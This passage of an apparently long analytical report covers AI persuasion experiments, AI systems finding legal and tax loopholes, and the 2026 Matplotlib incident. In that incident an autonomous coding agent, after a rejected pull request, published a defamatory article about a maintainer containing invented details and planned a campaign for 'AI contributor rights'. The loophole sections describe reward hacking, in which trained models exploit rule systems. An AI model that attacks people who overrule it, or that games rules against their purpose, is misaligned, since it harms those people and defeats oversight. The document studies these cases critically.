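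The methods that changed people's minds most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the AI eight strategies. Providing facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the other strategies raised it by 23.7 points, and helping people plan exactly when and how to act raised it by 21.2. The effect on support was not clearly correlated with the effect on signing, either across the eight strategies or across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment.

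A lack of correlation among eight strategies is weak evidence, especially since all eight got similar numbers of signatures. But the petition experiments also found that the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Canvassers and party organisers have long treated winning converts and turning out supporters as separate jobs. For a weaker party that wants to widen a conflict, turning out supporters may be easier, because the people it needs already agree with it.

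These results complicate the explanation based on claims. Facts about an issue produced few extra signatures, but the AI that raised so much for Save the Children also relied on facts. Those facts described what a donation would achieve, which may matter more to someone deciding whether to act.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their first three studies, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. They had not preregistered this survey, but they used the same statistical models as before.

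The first study by Chen and colleagues in 2025 included a follow-up after five weeks, which measured support for immigrants on an index from 1 to 5. The human persuader was a teacher in a three-minute video.

| Persuader and scale | Effect at once | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 1 to 5 | 0.363 | 0.206 after five weeks | 57% |
| Teacher's video, 1 to 5 | 0.349 | 0.196 after five weeks | 56% |
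| AI, 0 to 100 | 12.9 | 1.9 after 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders by text, 0 to 100 | 7.3 | 0.4 after 5 to 10 months | 5% |

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, reports that about a third of the effect in the experiments on elections remained after a month. The effect was more durable in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), where conversations with an AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points and the effects persisted for a month. These figures are hard to compare because the topics and measures differ, but most of the change in attitudes seems to disappear within a year.

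The decay does not mean the original effects weren't real. Some effect remained ten months later, which should not have happened if people had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect, and many people now talk to AI models every day, but no follow-up has yet tested this. The increase in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months, when the researchers gave people another £1 and asked them again.

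A temporary change of mind can still have a permanent result if the person votes or signs a petition before it fades. A persuader whose influence is short-lived therefore needs to reach people shortly before they decide.

### When someone answers back

In all these experiments the persuader was the only advocate in the conversation. Participants could object, but nobody with equal skill and preparation argued the other side.

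Humans have done well when they argued directly against AI. In 2019 IBM's Project Debater faced the champion debater Harish Natarajan before a live audience, arguing that governments should subsidise preschools. Support for the AI's side fell from 79 to 62 per cent, and opposition rose from 13 to 30 per cent. Most of the audience already agreed with the AI at the start, so it had few people left to win over, and it was far weaker than current models. Natarajan changed more minds, although more of the audience said the AI had taught them something than said the same of him.

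*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 written debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five independent people judged each debate. The AI won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Judges generally rated it above the humans for clarity and confidence, but no higher for evidence or for how convincing it was. A newer model would probably win more often, but this near-even record suggests that an AI's advantage may shrink when a capable opponent can challenge its claims.

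The political scientist James Druckman studied a similar effect with frames in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). He gave people classic problems in which the wording changes the choice, such as describing a health programme as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 die. The wording affected participants who saw only one version. When participants also saw the opposite wording, or discussed the problem with people who had seen it, the effect shrank and often disappeared.

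Those two wordings describe the same facts, but political frames usually draw attention to different facts. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested such frames in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). They asked Americans whether a group with extreme views should be allowed to hold a rally. People who heard about free speech were more willing to allow it, and people who heard about the risk of violence were less willing. Those who heard both arguments tended to choose the side that fitted their existing values.

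Competing frames do not always cancel each other out, however. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman first asked a separate group of people which arguments about urban growth they found strong. In the main experiment, a strong frame beat a weak one even when participants had encountered the weak one twice. Two strong frames on opposite sides pulled people back towards the middle. An AI that could predict which frames an audience would find strong would therefore have an advantage over an opponent who could not. But it would still be choosing among ideas that the audience was ready to accept, and an opponent with a strong frame could offset much of its gain.

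Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) tested the effect of timing by presenting opposing messages days or weeks apart. Many participants gave more weight to the latest message because the earlier one had faded. Those who had formed a firm opinion when they heard the first message were more likely to keep that opinion. The effects of AI conversations also fade, so an opponent who speaks later, but before the decision, could undo much of the AI's effect.

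### AI on both sides

If both sides in a dispute use equally good AI, neither has an obvious advantage in skill. Several experiments have had two AI models debate before human judges, mainly because researchers hope such debates will help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over unfamiliar facts about science and technology. One defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. Judges in another group questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, and their accuracy stayed at about half.

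A single advocate may still have been persuasive. It argued for the truth in some conversations and for the falsehood in others, so its effects on judges would cancel out in the average. Judges who watched a debate did somewhat better than guessing, which suggests that the true side had a small advantage when both advocates were equally able. Their improvement may overstate the benefit of debate, because they happened to start below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. There were only about a hundred judges in each condition.

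*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a similar comparison, with two copies of GPT-4o arguing over whether a claim was true. Judges could question either side, and both sides had to cite sources. The debates helped people judge the claims.

Accuracy also rose, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups of human judges and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not raise it further. AI models were less dependable judges. Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but, if anything, made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. In panels of copies of a single model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, while the reverse was true in panels of different models.

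All of these debates concerned facts, which the better side could cite. There is no factual answer to whether a shipment of nerve gas is a matter of regional safety or of the Senate's treaty power. An earlier experiment had found that a judge may favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time. None of these experiments had two AI models offer the same people rival frames for a political dispute, which would be the closest test of reframing when both sides have equal skill.

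### The listeners nobody tested

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to listen, usually for money. A campaign first has to find people and hold their attention, and some of the people it most needs will refuse to talk at all. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they thought the ordinary methods were much easier to expand, since a campaign can buy more television time whenever it has the money but cannot make voters open a chat window.

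People may also resist persuasion once they know what the persuader wants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy questions, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them before. The chatbot was less persuasive when participants first saw a card that disclosed its persuasive purpose and printed its instructions. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory made no detectable difference. The label "AI" alone seems to matter little, since Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human.

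The persuaders and participants were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends, or from doctors to their patients, can be unusually effective, and that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the listener already knows and trusts. Warren Magnuson, for example, had spent twenty-five years among the senators whose votes he wanted. An AI that talks to someone every day for years might earn comparable trust, but a single 14-minute conversation cannot test that.

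None of these studies involved persuading a serving official or judge about a decision within that person's power. Officials and judges hear from both sides, often in writing and over months, and have staff who can check claims. Judges have to publish reasons that other lawyers will attack, and legislators have to explain their votes to constituents and party leaders. An official may be convinced by an argument and still vote the other way because of the political consequences for him.

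## AI systems searching for gaps in law and regulation

People who find that the law already requires the result they want may not need to persuade anyone. In July 2017 John Cameron, a barrister in Perth, found that the Australian senator Scott Ludlam was still a citizen of New Zealand, where he was born. Since 1901 Australia's constitution has barred citizens of a foreign power from sitting in parliament, so Ludlam resigned. Other members looked into their own family histories, and by mid-2018 fifteen had resigned or lost their seats in court.

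Lawyers already knew about the clause. In 1999 the High Court had used it to disqualify a senator-elect, Heather Hill, who was still a British citizen. But few politicians had compared it with the citizenship laws of other countries, some of which make the children of emigrants citizens automatically. Barnaby Joyce, the deputy prime minister, was born in Australia but was also a New Zealand citizen through his father. Finding such problems requires reading across many bodies of law, which AI systems can do quickly.

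### Legal zero-days

In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know about it. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, apply the idea to law, with the Australian crisis as their main example. They set five criteria for a legal zero-day:

1. It is a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact.
2. It has an immediate effect, without a lawsuit or an official's decision.
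3. It comes from outside the legal system, which excludes new legislation and executive orders.
4. It seriously disrupts government or some other function of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to put right.

The Australian case fits these criteria less well than Sadler and Sherburn claim. They write that the discovery forced Joyce to resign, but he stayed in office for more than two months after announcing his second citizenship, until the High Court disqualified him. Removing him took a court ruling, which the second criterion excludes. He had renounced the citizenship by then, so he could stand again, and he won his seat back in December. Sadler and Sherburn also describe about 18 months in which normal government was paralysed. The crisis badly damaged a government with a majority of one, but the state kept working, and Parliament passed laws during that time, including one that legalised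 same-sex marriage.

Sadler and Sherburn worry that an AI could collect flaws like this and use them to invalidate AI safety laws or tie up regulators at a critical moment. To test whether models can find such flaws, they asked volunteer lawyers to plant some in real legislation on subjects such as food safety, copyright and citizenship. In one puzzle, a lawyer slightly narrowed a few technical definitions. The new wording looked unremarkable but legalised a range of conduct that the law was supposed to forbid. Each puzzle took a lawyer three to ten hours to write.

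The models received shortened versions of the original and altered laws and had to explain what had gone seriously wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, solving 10 per cent of the puzzles, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 6.7 per cent. The other four models scored between 1.9 and 5.2 per cent. The highest score had a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points either way, so the test cannot show which model was best, or even that the highest score was reliably above zero. Sadler and Sherburn believe human experts would do much better, but they report no human scores.

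The test was easier than a real search because the models could compare the two versions of each law, but harder because only the planted flaw counted as a correct answer. The results date from the middle of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but nobody seems to have published a newer run of the test.

### Tax schemes that look as if they work

Tax law gives people a strong reason to look for loopholes, which are actions that comply with a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 known American tax-avoidance schemes, most of them from a public Internal Revenue Service list. They gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a scheme. A tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 answers and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would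 work. One of o1-preview's working schemes appeared to be new, since a thorough search found no earlier description of it.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a viable tax scheme from a correct one. A viable scheme has enough legal support that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties, while a correct one would also survive in court. Many schemes people use are only viable, and their users hope nobody audits them.

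The models were poor at recognising schemes that would fail. The researchers changed one step in each known scheme so that the scheme could not work on either standard. Claude Sonnet 4 still considered 20 of the 36 altered schemes viable, compared with 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 for o3. None of the three called an altered scheme correct, but this means little because the researchers had kept rewriting the altered steps until all three models rejected them. When models graded schemes that other models had invented, their grades agreed only loosely with the expert's.

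Someone who wants to use the models' ideas therefore needs an expert to sort them. Each scheme in the dataset took at least nine hours of expert time to construct and verify, and American tax lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour. If checking a model's proposal took as long, and 11 in 36 worked, the cost of finding one working scheme would be:

(36 ÷ 11) × 9 × $1,000 ≈ $29,000

A large company could easily afford that. Software may also reduce the cost. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes using language models to translate parts of the US tax code into Prolog, a programming language for formal logic. GPT-4o alone found an inconsistency in the tax code with only one of three prompting methods, while the Prolog program could check for it reliably.

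### Training a model on outcomes

AI models can find loopholes without being asked to look for them. In reinforcement learning, a computer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models trained this way often find ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also happens when the score depends on laws and regulations.

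SocioHack is a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two recreate real rules, on subjects such as bankruptcy, drug patents and airline tickets, as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those invented systems in fictional worlds. The researchers trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in each system. They gave the model the rules, its role and the way points were awarded, but did not tell it to look for loopholes.

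In each round the model wrote a group of plans. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out what actions each plan involved, simulated their effects and gave the outcome a score. The reward for a plan that complied with the rules was:

reward = e + q

Here e is 1 if the plan beat the best score from earlier rounds and 0.5 if it did not, and q runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring valid plan in the group to 1 for the highest. A plan that broke a rule earned nothing. Suppose one plan in a group of four breaks a rule, and only the best of the other three beats the earlier best score. The rewards are then 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.875. Training makes the two plans above that average more likely and the other two less likely, whether or not they serve the purpose of the rules.

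The researchers compared the loopholes the model found with those the authorities had closed. Recall is the share of the authorities' fixes that matched at least one of the model's strategies, and precision is the share of the model's strategies that matched a fix. The table compares training with three methods that made the same number of attempts without changing the model.

| Method | Recall, real rules (%) | Precision, real rules (%) | Recall, invented rules (%) | Recall, fictional worlds (%) |
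|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Many separate attempts | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated attempts, with loopholes closed after each round | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Combining and varying earlier attempts | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

Training helped on the real rules, but the untrained model had already found more than half of the known loopholes when given many tries. It may have read about some of them, since the researchers took these cases from news reports, forums and policy documents. In the fictional worlds, where memory should help less, many separate attempts beat training by more than eight points. A model trained on the real rules did better on the invented and fictional ones than a model trained on those directly, which suggests it had learned something general. But that comparison uses the best of several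 saved versions of the model, so it probably overstates the result.

Ordinary safeguards had little effect. Models often refused when the researchers asked them directly for weaknesses in a set of rules, but almost never refused when asked to earn as many points as possible. When the trained model reviewed its own strategies, it recognised only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by twenty delayed the model's discovery of its first loophole but barely changed how many it eventually found.

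### What happened when the rules changed

After each round, an AI system wrote a new rule to close each loophole the model had successfully used. The model saw these patches in the next round and had to obey them. On five of the real rule systems, Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding loopholes to the end, between 12 and 65 in each system, although its scores peaked early in most systems. Many patches banned the wording or the visible result of a strategy without removing what made it profitable, so the model wrote plans that complied with the patch but kept the same basic method.

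Liu and colleagues conclude that loopholes and patches keep evolving together without settling. Their figures also allow a more hopeful reading. In the last of the 100 rounds, no plans passed in four of the five systems, and 17 per cent passed in the fifth. Later loopholes were also generally worth less than early ones. A regulator might be satisfied with making a loophole unprofitable, even if variations on it were still possible.

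The simulation leaves out most of what a real regulator can do. Its patches were narrow bans, whereas a legislature can replace a detailed rule with a broad standard or remove the benefit that made the loophole attractive. The simulated institutions also had no lawyers who could argue that a plan was a sham. Gemini 3 Flash was both the simulator and the judge of whether a strategy matched a historical fix. Its matching was fairly reliable, agreeing with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs, but recognising a known loophole doesn't establish that a strategy would make money or survive a legal challenge. The researchers describe the results as evidence for a mechanism and not a measure of economic damage.

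Every real rule system in SocioHack had loopholes that people had already found and officials had already closed, so the recall figure does not measure how many gaps an ordinary law contains. A precision score based on past fixes also counts a real but previously unknown loophole as a mistake. About 13 per cent of the trained model's distinct strategies on the real rules matched no known fix, and lawyers would have to establish which of those were real loopholes.

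The drug patent case gives some idea of how slowly real institutions respond. The American law that the simulation recreates dates from 1984. In 2003 Congress limited one way of using it to delay cheaper competitors, and in 2013 the Supreme Court opened another to challenge under competition law. Bills to close further gaps were still before Congress in 2026. The model's early patches followed roughly the same order as the real reforms, and some later ones resembled the bills that had not passed. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such a model to test a draft law before it takes effect. Blair-Stanek and colleagues had a similar aim, and shared all 36 of their schemes with researchers at the IRS.

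### AI models compared with lawyers and judges

The value of a legal gap depends on how lawyers and judges will treat it. AI models are now good at explaining settled law. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked 16 American professors of contract law to choose between anonymous answers to 40 questions that students might ask. The professors chose an AI's answer over a colleague's about 75 per cent of the time. They thought 3.5 per cent of the AI answers might mislead or hinder a student, compared with 12.1 per cent of their colleagues' answers. They tended to prefer longer answers, but length and style explained only part of the difference. The study used models from 2025 and tested short answers that no opponent challenged.

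AI systems show a similar advantage in legal research. A study by Vals AI, a testing company, found that four AI products outscored a group of lawyers, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. The three largest legal research platforms did not take part.

Long assignments have been much harder. In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), which counts a task as a success only if the work passes every check. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that leading models completed fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks. The standard is severe because the benchmark has about 75,000 checks for some 1,200 tasks, or roughly 62 per task. A model that passed each check 96 per cent of the time, independently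 of the others, would complete only about 8 per cent of the tasks (0.96⁶²). The models' work could therefore be mostly good and still need a lawyer to find the mistakes.

Judging involves more than applying rules correctly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should govern a case, in which AI models applied the rules without error and human judges sometimes made mistakes. Posner doesn't conclude that the models would make better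 judges. He points out that law students also tend to apply rules rigidly, and that the published opinions models learn from don't always reveal a judge's real reasons.

A model that reasons this way could overestimate a loophole that the wording of a law allows but that offends a judge. It might do better if asked to predict how a particular judge would rule, though it would still have to learn that judge's habits from incomplete evidence. The same commercial model might also answer a legal question differently a few months later. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes how Carissa Chen found this by putting 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries.

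### More lawsuits, few victories

AI can affect courts without finding any gaps in the law, because it makes legal documents cheap to produce. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. The table gives their counts of lawsuits by people without lawyers, as reported in eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

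| Period | New suits by self-represented people | Share of civil filings |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–22, yearly average | About 23,000 | 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |
| 2026, up to May | 29,323 | |

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a similar rise across about 2.8 million filings, even after allowing for existing trends. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, the growth was mainly in cases that rely on standard documents, such as civil rights complaints, consumer credit disputes and foreclosures. We would expect this pattern if AI drafting were responsible, because a chatbot can fill in a standard complaint more easily than it can run a complex case. The timing also fits, but neither fact proves that AI caused the whole increase.

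Levy told MLex that it was still "very, very, very rare" for one of these plaintiffs to win (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*), but even a losing case can be expensive for other people. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* explains that the new cases contain more motions, each of which a judge must deal with. Employers have to pay lawyers to defend them against these suits. The law firm Fisher Phillips counted 49 per cent more employment suits by self-represented people in 2025 than the year before, according to Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Some defendants may settle a weak claim because fighting it would cost more, and a count of court victories would miss those settlements. Judges can respond by penalising filings that cite invented cases, a common fault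 of AI-written documents.

Government agencies that invite public comments on proposed rules can also receive large numbers of comments written by AI. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

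A large number of comments may achieve little on its own, however. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The fakes included millions on each side, and the commission went ahead with the repeal. American agencies have to respond to significant arguments, but they don't have to follow the majority of commenters. Thousands of different, well-researched objections, which AI now makes much easier to write, would therefore give an agency more trouble than millions of copies of one letter.

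### Gaining from a gap

Evelyn Gregory tried to use a gap in American tax law to reduce her tax by following the wording of the rules on company reorganisations. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against her because the reorganisation had no business purpose and was not the kind of transaction Congress had meant. Congress wrote a version of this principle into the tax code in 2010, with a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer had not disclosed the scheme. A scheme that follows the wording of the law but not its purpose can therefore cost its user more than paying the tax would have.

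Judges sometimes put a law's wording ahead of its purpose. In the Australian citizenship cases, the government argued that the constitution was meant to prevent divided loyalties, so it should not disqualify people who did not know they were foreign citizens. The High Court preferred the ordinary meaning of the text, and Barnaby Joyce lost his seat. An AI looking for gaps would have to predict which approach a court will take, and lawyers often disagree about that in close cases.

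Legislatures can also take away what someone has gained from a gap in the law. In February 2012 the British government announced that it would close two tax schemes used by Barclays, one of them retrospectively, and said this would protect more than £500 million in tax. But such a quick response is unusual. O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025), in *Future frontiers for research in law and AI*, point out that constitutional government is often slow on purpose, which could give AI systems time to find and use gaps before lawmakers respond. They call for research into faster ways to fix laws within constitutional limits.

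People can profit from some legal gaps without going to court. A taxpayer using a loophole only has to file a return, and the tax authority then has to notice the loophole and object, so whoever found the gap benefits from delay. Someone who needs a court to order a change is in a weaker position, because they must first have standing, the recognised right to bring a claim. They may also have to shape the claim to fit the court's powers, as the Philippines did when it brought its case against China before a tribunal. An AI system cannot sue in its own name, so it would need a person or organisation with standing to act for it.

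An Australian case shows how much this matters. Peter Alley lost the 2016 election in his district to David Gillespie, a member of the governing coalition. Alley argued that Gillespie had broken another part of the constitutional section that disqualified Joyce, because Gillespie's company owned a shopping centre where a tenant ran a licensed post office. He sued under an act that lets anyone claim a penalty from a disqualified member. In March 2018 the High Court held that it could not decide Gillespie's eligibility in that kind of case. The deadline for challenging the election had passed, which left the House of Representatives to decide the question or refer it to the court. It did neither, and Gillespie kept his seat.

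## An AI agent that recast a code rejection as discrimination

Researchers set the tasks in all the AI studies described so far. In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions online, tried to redefine a real dispute, apparently without anyone asking it to. It had submitted a small code change to a software project, and a volunteer had rejected it under the project's rules. The agent then published an article accusing him of prejudice. Many strangers took the agent's side, but the project did not accept the code.

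### The code change and the accusation

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code, called a "pull request", and volunteer maintainers decide whether to accept it. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted one that changed three files to use a faster way of combining arrays of numbers. By the agent's own measurements, this cut the operation's time by 36 per cent, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18.

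Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request, saying that the agent's website identified it as an AI and that the project wanted human contributors for this task. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the affair, he explains that coding agents had been sending open-source projects a surge of poor work, so Matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code. The task was also a "good first issue", which the maintainers set aside to teach beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and spent longer writing it up for a newcomer than it would have taken him to make the change.

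Matplotlib had restricted the use of AI before the agent submitted its code. A November 2025 copy of its *Contributing guide* told people not to post the output of language models as comments. An older version had only advised them to be wary of doing so.

The agent's article, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", appeared on its blog on 11 February and claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent had searched his record and found at least seven of his own speed improvements to Matplotlib that had been accepted. One had saved 25 per cent, so the agent called him a hypocrite for turning down a saving of 36 per cent. The article also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to it in the pull request's discussion on GitHub, which hosts Matplotlib's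 code. Willison (2026) reproduces the comment, which ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), called the article a "counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. It outlined a possible appeal to the other maintainers and a record of future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". A human activist might well turn one grievance into a general cause in the same way and take it to a wider audience. Language models learn from many angry posts by human activists, so the plan may reflect the style of those posts more than any lasting aim.

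### What the operator had told it

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. Its operator came forward anonymously six days after the article. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" and said its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator reported usually sending it messages of five to ten words and, when it passed on a maintainer's comment, usually telling it to respond without asking. The operator denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the article before it was published.

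The operator apologized only conditionally, writing "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*.

The operator also released the agent's "soul document", a file in plain English that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, to champion free speech, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

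Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave each a probability.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | It was active day and night for 59 hours and published the article 8 hours in, faster than a person could have done the research | Nobody else has seen the operator's messages |
| The operator ordered or approved the article | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout, and waited six days to come forward | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would be unlikely to want |
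| A human wrote it while posing as an AI | 5% | People had posed as bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | The writing and the timing both look automated |

The activity record is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could still have sent a short instruction at some point in those 59 hours, and had an obvious reason to deny it. Under either of the first two explanations, a language model probably wrote the accusation of discrimination. Outsiders don't know which model it was, because the operator switched between several from different companies, so the case doesn't show what any particular model can do.

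### An appeal to merit and equal treatment

In Krebs and Jackson's model, the agent was the claimant and Shambaugh was the opponent. The public was first the people who work on Matplotlib, and later anyone who read about the quarrel. The agent's frame was discrimination, and the implication was that Matplotlib should judge the code on its merits.

This frame drew on values that open-source developers hold. They say that good work counts whoever wrote it, and they welcome strangers. The agent accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy to pre-empt his replies. If speed was a good enough reason to accept his own changes, he needed to explain why it wasn't a good enough reason to accept the agent's.

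Shambaugh explained the rejection in his reply on GitHub. He agreed that speed mattered, but called it one consideration among many, including the burden of reviewing code, trust, and the health of the community. Another goal was to bring in new programmers, and the agent's request worked against it. In the model's terms, he accepted much of the frame but rejected the implication. Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, added that reviewers' time was scarce and that whoever ran an agent should check its code before submitting it.

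Shambaugh also made the agent's conduct an issue. He wrote that, whatever one thought of the policy, a public accusation of prejudice was a "wholly inappropriate" response to a closed pull request. Such an attack would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he held off and told the agent, "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same," which made it hard to portray him as a bully.

The agent's frame had another weakness. It used the language of civil rights, and "prejudice" implies that people can treat an AI unjustly. Some readers accepted this, but most did not agree that the agent belonged to a group with such rights. Under Shambaugh's first post, one commenter asked people to replace "bot" with "black" in another reader's call to keep unsupervised bots out. Several replied that the comparison insulted black people, while a commenter who identified as black defended it.

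### Who sided with the agent

By 13 February the agent's comment on GitHub had 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), so fewer than 3 per cent of these votes supported it. But Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet took the agent's side. This generally happened where someone had linked directly to the agent's article, without his account or the full discussion.

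His estimate is the impression of one person with a stake in the dispute, and people who follow Matplotlib on GitHub would probably have favoured its maintainers anyway. The pattern still fits Druckman's experiments on competing frames.

Shambaugh was able to give his side quickly. He knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and could spare several hours that day to draft a reply. But he could not control what others reported. The news site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the incident and admitted that AI had invented quotations the article attributed to him.

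He believes that the attack, "ineffectual as it was", would work today on the right person. A maintainer might give in if they had a secret, or feared that an employer's AI would find the article and treat it as true. That is plausible, but such a maintainer would be yielding to a threat, which can work without reframing the dispute or winning public sympathy.

### Why the maintainers did not give way

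Only the maintainers could add the agent's code to Matplotlib, and they did not depend on votes or money from the readers who agreed with the agent. They did depend on other contributors, who had good reason to like a policy that saved them from reviewing machine-written code. Giving in would also have encouraged other agents to try the same thing.

The project lost almost nothing by refusing the change. The agent had demanded that its code be judged on merit. When the maintainers discussed it further, they decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the change from a human either.

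Matplotlib's licence allows anyone to copy and modify the library, so the agent could have published its own faster version, but it could not have made millions of people trust and download it.

Later on 11 February the agent posted an apology, acknowledging that it had broken the project's code of conduct and telling Shambaugh that its response had been "inappropriate and personal". Language models readily apologise when people criticise them, so this may not be a case of rhetorical coercion working in reverse, with the claimant running out of replies. The agent's later behaviour was also mixed. The article stayed online, and the agent continued to send code to other projects. In a later comment, which Shambaugh quotes, it wrote that its operator's advice not to waste time arguing with maintainers came only after the incident. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down,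 and its GitHub account became inactive.

Matplotlib did not change its rules in the agent's favour. By June 2026 its list of unacceptable uses of AI included bots and agents that submit code or comments directly, and the project warned that it would close AI-generated pull requests for "good first issues". In late February that year, developers of NuttX, an unrelated operating system, began voting on whether to adopt Matplotlib's AI policy.

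### Fake identities

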